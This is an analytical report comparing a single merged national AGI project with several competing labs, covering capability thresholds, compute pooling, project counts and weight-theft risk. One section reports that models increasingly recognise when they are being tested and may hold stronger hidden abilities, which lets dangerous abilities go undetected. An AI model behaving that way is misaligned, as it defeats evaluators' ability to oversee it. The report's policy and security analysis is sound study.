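Racing and loss of control build up over a period, so an interval between two thresholds suits them better than a single threshold. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a set of expert papers that consider, among other things, whether the greatest risks come in the ambiguous period before AGI. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report on related grounds, saying its argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it.

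In Gan's model, capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and a company at full speed covers the distance in 18 months. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only about three, but Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half. A comparison of scenarios at the Automated Coder would come before almost all the danger, and one at TED-AI would come after it. Real danger may not be concentrated in this way, but if it is, a comparison at a single capability level can miss most of it.

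An interval also gives the time between milestones, which Larsen prefers to state. But it requires defining and observing a second threshold, which is usually more distant and vaguer.

### Uneven abilities, failing tests and unreleased models

Even a well-chosen level can be hard to measure because AI systems have very uneven abilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. Two systems could both average 70, one with 90 for programming and 50 for biology and the other with the reverse, and they would be dangerous in different ways. The level should therefore be defined by a capability profile, with a minimum in each area that matters for the harm being considered, instead of by an average.

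Tests also stop being informative once models can do nearly everything on them. The LessWrong user wunan pointed out in *wunan's shortform* that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Companies then rely on softer evidence, such as staff surveys. METR thought the survey in Anthropic's earlier risk report was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Even if the staff rated themselves accurately, a threshold based on a 12-fold increase in productivity would be very different from one based on a 12-fold increase in the rate of progress.

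Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. By August, 26 per cent of the measured work had reached AL4, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This measure will not reach its maximum until AI does all the work. But Anthropic does the grading itself, and the industry has no standard method for it.

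Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its August report, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Both problems make models appear to reach a threshold later than they do.

The biggest obstacle for outsiders may be that companies keep their best models to themselves. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than anything the public had seen. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept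 its old pace. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

Anthropic was also less candid in its public documents than in its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

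Secrecy can bias the comparison. Competing companies have a commercial reason to release good models quickly, while a single national project might release very little. An analyst who dated the capability threshold by public releases would think the single project reached it later than it did, and would attribute the project's risks to a weaker system than the one it had.

### One threshold in full

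The threshold below is suitable for assessing the risks of theft and loss of control. It is based on Anthropic's idea of a model that could replace its research staff, but fixes the company and the date so that the same standard applies to every project.

A project reaches the level on the first day that its most capable system, released or not, could do all the work of a reference company's research scientists and engineers for six months. The system must cost no more than employing them and must not slow the company's progress by more than a tenth. The reference company is Anthropic with the staff, computing power and AI tools it had in October 2026.

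The six months and the tenth are judgements that another analyst could change. The level is connected fairly directly to harm, because a thief who copied such a system would still need chips but hardly any researchers, and a project that relied on it could keep advancing after its own staff had stopped understanding the work. AI development has not yet reached this level, which leaves time for the scenarios to diverge. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, and METR found in October that people still controlled the research. Both scenarios should reach the level eventually, unless a single project deliberately holds back AI research.

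The best evidence would come from a trial on real work. The project would list the research it planned for the next six months, including decisions about what to study, and randomly assign each piece either to the AI alone or to people with the tools of October 2026. Outside evaluators would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, though some remain. A project in a close race might refuse to spend six months this way. The evaluators would then have to check whether close to all of the work was at AL5, as it should be, and use an 80 per cent time horizon of at least a year as a cross-check. In August 2026 no area of Anthropic's research had reached AL5.

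The date should carry a margin of at least six months either way. Kokotajlo's change of mind about the required time horizon shifted the date by about that much. For Anthropic's doubling threshold, almost four months passed between the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible and the company's own declaration, even with evaluators inside the company. If the estimated gap between one project and several is smaller than the margin, the analyst should run the comparison twice, once with the single project reaching the capability level first and once with the several projects reaching it first. An error that shifts both dates equally leaves the gap unchanged, but extra secrecy in one scenario would change the estimated gap.

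## Estimating when the level is reached and by how many projects

To compare the scenarios at a given level of capability, an analyst needs to estimate when a single project would reach it, when the first of several projects would, and roughly which others would follow. The gap between the two dates is easier to estimate than either date, because it depends mainly on what merging the projects would change. Analysts have measured the change in computing power best.

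### A national project on the scale of Apollo

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private chips and paid for more. It neither predicts nor recommends such a project.

Berg and Ho started from the peak annual spending of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo reached 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 per cent going on hardware. A dollar spent on the H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard of comparison, buys about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and they assumed that this figure would improve by 30 per cent a year. Three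 years of spending would then buy about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, using a low-precision number format that doubles the speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and got 27 million H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed as the actual mix of chips. They estimated that a 100-day run on that fleet would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the same utilisation and number format as before, the result is closer to 1.8 × 10^29. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest run known at the time and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

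They estimated that powering so many chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. They thought the country could supply this, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho applied the 40 per cent utilisation to electricity, as if a chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed drew only 40 per cent of its peak power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected newer chips to bring this down to 0.55 kilowatts in 2027. At that rate, 27 million H100e would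 need about 15 gigawatts, twice what Berg and Ho allowed. A project could spread the run over several sites, but getting enough power would still be a significant problem.

Berg and Ho conclude that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of trend. The largest training run they knew of, for xAI's Grok 3 (released in February 2025), used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about August 2029, 20 months after the end of 2027.

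Little of this gain comes from the government's money. Berg and Ho note that American companies would spend roughly $244 billion a year on Nvidia's hardware anyway if the trend continued. The gain equals two years of fourfold annual growth, or a factor of 16. They estimate that merging existing compute would multiply the largest project's share by four or five, which leaves a factor of three or four. That remainder has to come mostly from devoting more of the chips to a single run, which a private company could also do if it cut back its experiments and its service to customers. A comparison of one project with several should therefore count only the factor of four or five from merging.

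Private spending has since exceeded the sums they assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, equivalent to 3 per cent of American GDP and four times the Apollo figure. The $600 billion projected for the United States alone is more than double the Apollo figure. A government that spent at Apollo's rate in 2027 would therefore spend less than private companies.

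### Time gained by pooling compute

A short formula turns a pooling factor into time. Suppose that the largest company has compute C today and that its compute grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it has C × g^t. A merger gives the new project k times as much, or k × C. The unmerged company would have reached that size after Δ years, where g^Δ = k. Taking logarithms:

Δ = ln(k) / ln(g)

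If compute grows fourfold each year, a pooling factor of four gains the project 12 months and a factor of five gains it 14, which matches Berg and Ho's "about a year". The project gains this time only once. If its compute then grows at the same rate as the company's would have, its lead stays at Δ years.

More recent data give a slightly smaller factor. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.62 million. The total is 6.13 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's amount, which corresponds to a gain of 11 months. The figure for Google DeepMind is particularly uncertain and could be as high as 2.55 million. In that case Google DeepMind would be the largest project, the factor would fall to 2.8 and the gain would fall to nine months.

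The result also depends on which compute the project pools. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If the other companies did the same, a merged project that stopped serving customers would have seven times as much compute for research as OpenAI had. At the extreme, the government could take every AI chip that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own. Epoch AI puts their holdings at 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100 equivalents, which is eight times OpenAI's total.

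| What the project pools | Pooling factor | Time gained at 4× yearly growth | Time gained at 3× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the five leading American developers | 3.5 | 11 months | 14 months |
| The same, with none of it serving customers | 7 | 17 months | 21 months |
| All AI chips owned by the five largest cloud and internet companies | 8 | 18 months | 23 months |

Pooling saves more time when growth is slower, because an unmerged company would need longer to reach the same size. Growth may well slow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow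 only as fast as the supply of chips.

The same trend shrinks the pooling factor, so the longer a government waits to merge the companies, the less compute the leader would gain. A company with 20 per cent of the world's compute can gain at most a factor of five by merging with all the others. A company with half can gain at most a factor of two, which equals six months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading company's share would rise from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent by the end of 2027, reaching 9 per cent around the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at that point at 10 to 15 per cent, so compute is concentrating slightly faster than he forecast.

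All these figures assume that the chips' computing power can simply be added together. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so merging the two would mostly pool rental contracts. The chips are a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon designs in many different places. H100e is based only on their peak speeds, and a single training run spread across all of them would probably achieve much less than the total.

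### From compute to capability

The formula counts only growth in raw compute, but better algorithms also move a project towards a capability threshold, and a merger does not multiply algorithmic efficiency by 3.5. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that algorithms make training between 1.8 and 5.3 times as efficient each year. If raw compute also grows fourfold each year, effective compute, which combines the two, grows by a factor of 7 to 21. Pooling the five American developers' chips then saves five to eight months, about half the figure for raw compute.

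Pooling could raise that estimate in two ways. Larger budgets would pay for more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and researchers from five companies could combine methods that each company now keeps secret. There is no reliable estimate of how large either effect would be.

Organisations also differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and GPT-5 only 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both figures speculative. By the formula, a 7.6-fold advantage should have put xAI about a year and a half ahead. But Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's benchmark index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Six months later Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.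 Moonshot could draw on what the field had learned in between, and companies also use their chips for work other than training runs. Even so, the difference in how effectively two organisations used compute was large enough to cancel an advantage twice as big as the one a merger would bring.

### Disagreement over whether merging speeds progress

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson left open whether bureaucracy and reduced innovation would cancel the gain from pooled compute. In the discussion of the paper, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, said that a merger would massively slow progress and that this was the most important consideration. Davidson took him to mean that the delay would be welcome because it would leave more time to make AI safe. Davidson found this position reasonable, but he did not want bureaucracy to cause the delay, because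 bureaucracy would also make the project worse at reducing risk.

The readers who replied looked to history for evidence. One asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme, and the answer was that hardly any western group had worked on a bomb before the Manhattan Project. The project therefore shows the effect of starting an effort, but is little evidence about the effect of merging several. Nuclear fusion seemed a better case. In the 1960s many groups were testing different designs. Then supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field, used its scaling laws to argue for one very large device instead of many small ones. They won most of the funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow.

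Another reader thought this reversed cause and effect, because fusion needed magnets, materials and electronics that did not exist in the 1960s, and the difficulty had led to centralisation. The reply was that researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s but did not, and that many of today's fusion companies use 1960s designs that the large projects had passed over.

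The history of fusion is weak evidence because nobody can rerun it, but the argument for tokamaks closely resembles the argument for pooling AI chips. Both rely on scaling laws to justify building one very large machine. A single project loses little by concentrating on today's methods if they are enough to reach the threshold, but several projects are more likely to find a new idea if one is needed.

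Another objection, raised in the discussion under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, was that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which directions to pursue and how to fix a failing training run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. The size of this effect depends on how much organisations differ. If the dates on which five companies would reach a level were independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of six months, the first company would arrive about seven months before the mean date. That is as much as pooling compute is likely to gain. Real companies copy each other and depend on the same suppliers, so their dates are linked and the advantage is smaller.

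The form of the merger matters here, because closing every project except the leader and giving it the others' chips would keep a management that has already proved itself, while combining five staffs under a new government agency would not. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress, but could imagine changing their mind if the central project had far more compute. Given the record of Grok 4, 3.5 times as much hardly seems enough to justify that change.

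Some of the work also has to happen in order. Before a very large run, developers do smaller experiments and trial runs to find out what will go wrong. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more effort than OpenAI expected. Extra chips let developers run more experiments at once, but they do not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The problem is much worse for a 500-fold increase in less than three years than for a 3.5-fold increase.

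One reader thought that a monopoly would speed up AI development, because a single project could charge far more for its services and pay its researchers less, leaving more money for chips. This argument is stronger now that spending on AI takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Hadshar and Davidson's side replied that such a project could sell its weaker models at a large mark-up, keep the best for its own research, and still have more money than a competitor.

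Fewer people would have to agree to a pause with a single project than with several, though a pause might be politically harder if a government had set up the project to beat China. A deliberate pause near a dangerous threshold affects when the level is reached differently from everyday bureaucracy, so an analyst should estimate the pause's probability and length separately.

Much of the disagreement may come from people having different capability levels in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pooling is worth six months of progress, that the reorganisation halts work for three months, and that the merged project then advances at 80 per cent of the leading company's pace. If the companies would have reached a level in 12 months, the merged project reaches it in 10.5 months ((12 − 6) / 0.8 + 3). If they would have needed 36 months, it takes 40.5. The two scenarios tie at 18 months,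 so on these numbers a merger brings nearer levels forward and delays more distant ones.

### Counting the models

The number of projects today is a poor guide to how many will reach the threshold, because some will run out of money or chips and new ones may appear. No forecast of the number of developers is available, but in May 2025 Epoch AI projected the number of large models.

Epoch AI projected how many models will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on hardware, the speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then spread the year's other models below that maximum in the pattern seen between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many are expected to come within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it drew as many models from this distribution as it expected that year and counted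 those above 10^26 FLOP. It ran the projection for three scenarios, and the median one continues past trends.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
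| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The totals are a poor guide to how many projects will be at the frontier, because one company can train several such models and a run of 10^26 FLOP would be only average by 2030. The row for models near the largest run is more useful, although it also counts models rather than projects, and its range of 3 to 56 is wide enough to fit almost any estimate. The projection also leaves out models that companies never reveal, and it counts all the versions a company makes from one pre-training run as a single model.

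It has become hard to count the models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model known to have passed that level, and Grok 4 followed. Developers have since published so little that Epoch AI has few compute estimates for closed models after early 2025, and its May 2026 data have none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether there will be 10 or 80 such models by January.

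Kimi K2.5 shows a more serious weakness in counting projects by compute. It was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, but scored within two points of GPT-5. An analyst who used compute to decide which projects were close to the frontier would have left out its developer, Moonshot.

Limited funding is still likely to reduce the number of projects that reach the level. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. That is roughly half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025, although xAI is also building more. Compute can therefore move from a weaker project to a stronger one without a merger. In China, the six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. They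 have kept up so far with much less revenue, but they would find it harder to reach a level that needs far larger training runs.

### Turning score gaps into time

Test scores offer another way to estimate which projects will reach the level and when. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of five points equals about four months of progress.

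Moonshot's Kimi K3 provides a check on the conversion from points to months. It scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026, and the best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. The gap of 5.2 points converts to 4.4 months. The first model to score at least as high as Kimi K3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, also 4.4 months earlier. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about two months either way.

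Converting points to months works less well elsewhere. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. The two measures need not match, because scores advance in jumps and an average gap may include weeks in which the next open-weight model is nearly ready but not yet released. The rate may also be changing. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it might, five points correspond to only two months.

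Estimates of the Chinese lag vary with the period and the ability measured. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *AI Radar #31*, put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind by release date. His estimate does not account for the model's missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks or its training, which relied partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence in October 2026, six to seven months behind in that area. That figure is more relevant to an analyst worried about hacking than the shorter lag shown by the general index.

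Forecasters think much longer lags are possible. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. An American model had passed that score in April 2026, so the forecast implied a 27 per cent chance that the Chinese lag would exceed ten months.

### The first arrival and the later ones

For each developer, the table below lists its best score in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026 and the first model from any developer that scored at least as high.

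| Developer | Best score | Released in 2026 | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 9 June | its own | none |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 23 April | its own | none |
| Moonshot (China) | 157.3 | 16 July | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | 156.4 | 2 August | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 13 August | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 5.3 months |
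| Meta | 155.2 | 5 August | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.9 months |
| xAI | 156.2 | 12 August | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | 155.2 | 13 August | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 months |
| Z.ai (China) | 152.0 | 16 June | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |

The order below the top two means little because the differences are smaller than the errors in the estimates. Google DeepMind's entry is from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, and its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was only about two months behind in February. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models, Chinese companies are further behind than they appear.

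The table shows that the number of projects depends on how long one waits after the first. In the summer of 2026, two developers were level to within two months, six were within six months of the frontier, and nine were within seven. An analyst should therefore state a time window along with the number. The right window depends on the harm being considered. A few weeks might matter in a race, whereas a customer looking for another supplier could wait half a year.

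If the lags in the table still hold at the threshold, they show how a merger of the five American developers would change the number of projects that reach it. Month 0 is the date when the first of the five would have reached the threshold on its own. Without a merger, a second American company reaches it by about month 2, Moonshot reaches it in month 4, and nine projects have reached it by month 7. With a merger, only five projects have reached it by month 7, one American and four Chinese.

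If the merger speeds up the American project by six months, the project reaches the level in month −6 and is the only one there for about ten months. If bureaucracy and reorganisation delay it by three months overall, it reaches the level in month 3, about six weeks before Moonshot. If they delay it by six months, Moonshot and Alibaba reach the level first.

An American merger would probably change the dates at which Chinese developers reach the level. They might speed up in response. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly on Claude's output, and a national project that released little would give Chinese developers much less to learn from. Their lag behind a project that didn't sell access to its models could therefore be considerably longer than their present lag behind companies that do.

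## Estimating the risk that model weights are stolen

Comparing one project with several at equal capability requires estimating how likely somebody is to steal the weights of an American system at the threshold in each case. Such an estimate would normally start from past thefts, but almost none are on record.

### Known thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also found that security was uneven across the industry. However, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which many companies and officials now use as a reference, counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

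In the most serious publicly known incident since then, contractors used a model without authorization but took no weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to access Anthropic models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from an outside tip. This month the Financial Times reported on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the story, the report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

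The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are secure. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has already happened, and that the public would have heard about one theft in five. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. Even if every theft became public, a few years without one would not rule out a high risk. If each of five companies had an 18 per cent chance of losing its weights every year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no thefts in three years.

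### What grows with the number of projects and what grows with size

With so little history to go on, an analyst has to reason from what a thief would face. A project's "attack surface" is all the points where an intruder could get in. Davidson and Hadshar point out that part of the total attack surface grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security system and its own models to protect. Another part grows with the total number of people and buildings. A merger shrinks only the first part, and the second grows if the government also hires heavily.

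In Hadshar's example, one project of 1,000 people replaces three laboratories of 100 people each, which could raise or lower the risk of theft. Suppose that each security system has a 10 per cent chance of failing within a year, and that each employee has a one in 2,000 chance of giving the weights away. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats all the failures as independent.

| | Security systems | Staff | Chance of theft |
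|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories of 100 | 3 | 300 | 37% |
| One project of 300 | 1 | 300 | 23% |
| One project of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 45% |

Merging the laboratories without hiring anyone cuts the risk considerably, but the enlarged project is at greater risk than the laboratories it replaced. With these numbers, the merger reduces the risk only if the project has fewer than about 720 staff.

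Total headcount probably exaggerates the danger, because most employees do not need access to the weights. RAND recommends giving fewer people access. Some of its experts insisted that the weights could be secure only if that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. If every project gave only 30 people access, the chance of theft in the example would be 30 per cent for the three laboratories and 11 per cent for the project with 1,000 employees. The result therefore depends more on how a project controls access than on how many people it employs.

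A project's size affects the risk of know-how being stolen more than the risk of weights being stolen. Weights take up terabytes, so a project can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Training methods are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that they are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. A merged project in which 1,000 people knew the best methods of several companies would be an attractive place to recruit a spy, even if its weights were very well protected.

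### One target or three

A reader of the note by Davidson and Hadshar made the best-known calculation about theft. Say that a hacker has a 50 per cent chance of success against a single centralised project. Three projects with different security measures would give the hacker three independent chances. At 50 per cent each, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The reader granted that attackers might have to divide their resources, and might be less interested in the first place, so that each chance fell to 33 per cent. The total is then

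1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70 per cent

The calculation shows how much safer each of the smaller projects has to be, which is useful even if the numbers are made up, as the reader said. If a single project has a 50 per cent chance of theft, three projects are as safe as one when (1 − p)³ = 0.5, where p is the chance of theft from each. This gives p = 21 per cent. Two projects would need 29 per cent each, and five would need 13 per cent.

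Dividing an attacker's effort among several companies probably does not lower the chance of success against each one that much. RAND notes that a state can reuse its tools and infrastructure many times, so one more attack costs far less than developing the capability. If a foreign intelligence service can attack three companies almost as easily as one, the chance that at least one company's weights are stolen is closer to 87.5 per cent than to 70.

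Differences between the companies increase the risk. Suppose two have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights and the third has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one loses its weights is then about 60 per cent. If all three had the same average chance, about 23 per cent each, it would be 55 per cent. A thief who can tell which company is the weakest will also concentrate on it.

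Shared weaknesses reduce the total. Several American companies rent computing power from the same cloud firms and use the same kinds of chip, so one flaw might expose all of them. Let c be the chance that a shared flaw gives a thief access to all three, and keep each company's overall chance at 33 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is then

1 − 0.67³ / (1 − c)²

If c is 20 per cent, the companies' total risk is 53 per cent. The total falls to 50 per cent, the same as for the single project, when c is about 22 per cent, which means that two-thirds of each company's risk comes from flaws it shares with the others. If all of the risk came from shared flaws, the total would be only 33 per cent, but it seems unlikely that all of it does, because an employee who takes a bribe or an intruder who gets into a building usually compromises only one company.

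### Stealing from a project that is behind

The reader's calculation assumes that all three projects have similar systems. When the leading company reaches the threshold, though, no other company has a model at that level. If the lags between American developers in the summer of 2026 still held, a second company would follow after about two months and three more after five or six. Even with five projects, a thief would have fewer than two such models to target on average during the first six months, and about 3.4 over the first year.

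Stealing the weights of an American company six months behind the frontier would add little general capability for the best Chinese developer, which was 4.4 months behind last summer. A criminal group would gain more, unless it could download an equally good model. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones this spring. If that gap persisted at dangerous levels of capability, thieves would gain little by stealing from the slower American projects. If developers stopped publishing such models, the weakest American company could become the easiest place to steal one.

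The time a thief saves is also limited by how far behind it was. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Chinese developers are months behind, so a theft could save them years only if the American lead became much longer.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study provides a scale for rating a project's defences. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop.

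| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | 8 |

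The levels are cumulative, and each comes with suggested measures. In an example RAND (2024) gave when it announced the study, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of carrying out a certain kind of attack, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An analyst who puts a percentage on the risk of theft at SL4 or SL5 is therefore taking a side in that unresolved dispute. RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

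A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make it possible. In March 2026 it published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force expects the main user to be a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, which is roughly the threshold defined earlier for theft.

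Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard would put development on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in enclosures within that network, each in a single building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. They warn that training a model across several sites might be infeasible under these rules. This is a serious difficulty for a merger, because the pooled chips would be in many places. An analyst who assumes a single project has SL5 security should not also assume that it can use all the companies' chips for one training run.

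### Incentive or motivation

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merger would give China a stronger "motivation" to steal the weights, even at equal capability. By putting all its resources into one project, the American government would signal that it thought AGI decisive and meant to dominate. Chinese leaders who had been unsure might then decide to commit all their resources too, and invest much more in stealing the weights. The commenter, who held that equally capable systems are equally worth stealing, took this to mean that China would either copy American priorities or compete for competition's sake, and considered neither a rational incentive.

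The distinction is less clear than that exchange suggests. If a government learns from a rival's behaviour that a technology is more valuable than it had thought, it is rational to try harder to obtain it. A merger could also create an ordinary incentive to steal weights. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If a national project cut off some of that supply, stolen weights of the same capability would be worth more to Chinese developers.

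The date when the American project reaches the threshold also affects China's incentive to steal the weights. If a merger brought that date forward by six months, China's best developer would then be about ten months behind instead of about four, so it would save more time by stealing them. That difference is part of the timing effect.

Much depends on why the government merges the projects. The commenter pointed out that the aim could be to make the technology safe. Hadshar agreed that this would make a difference, but she thought a merger for safety was much less likely than one to beat China.

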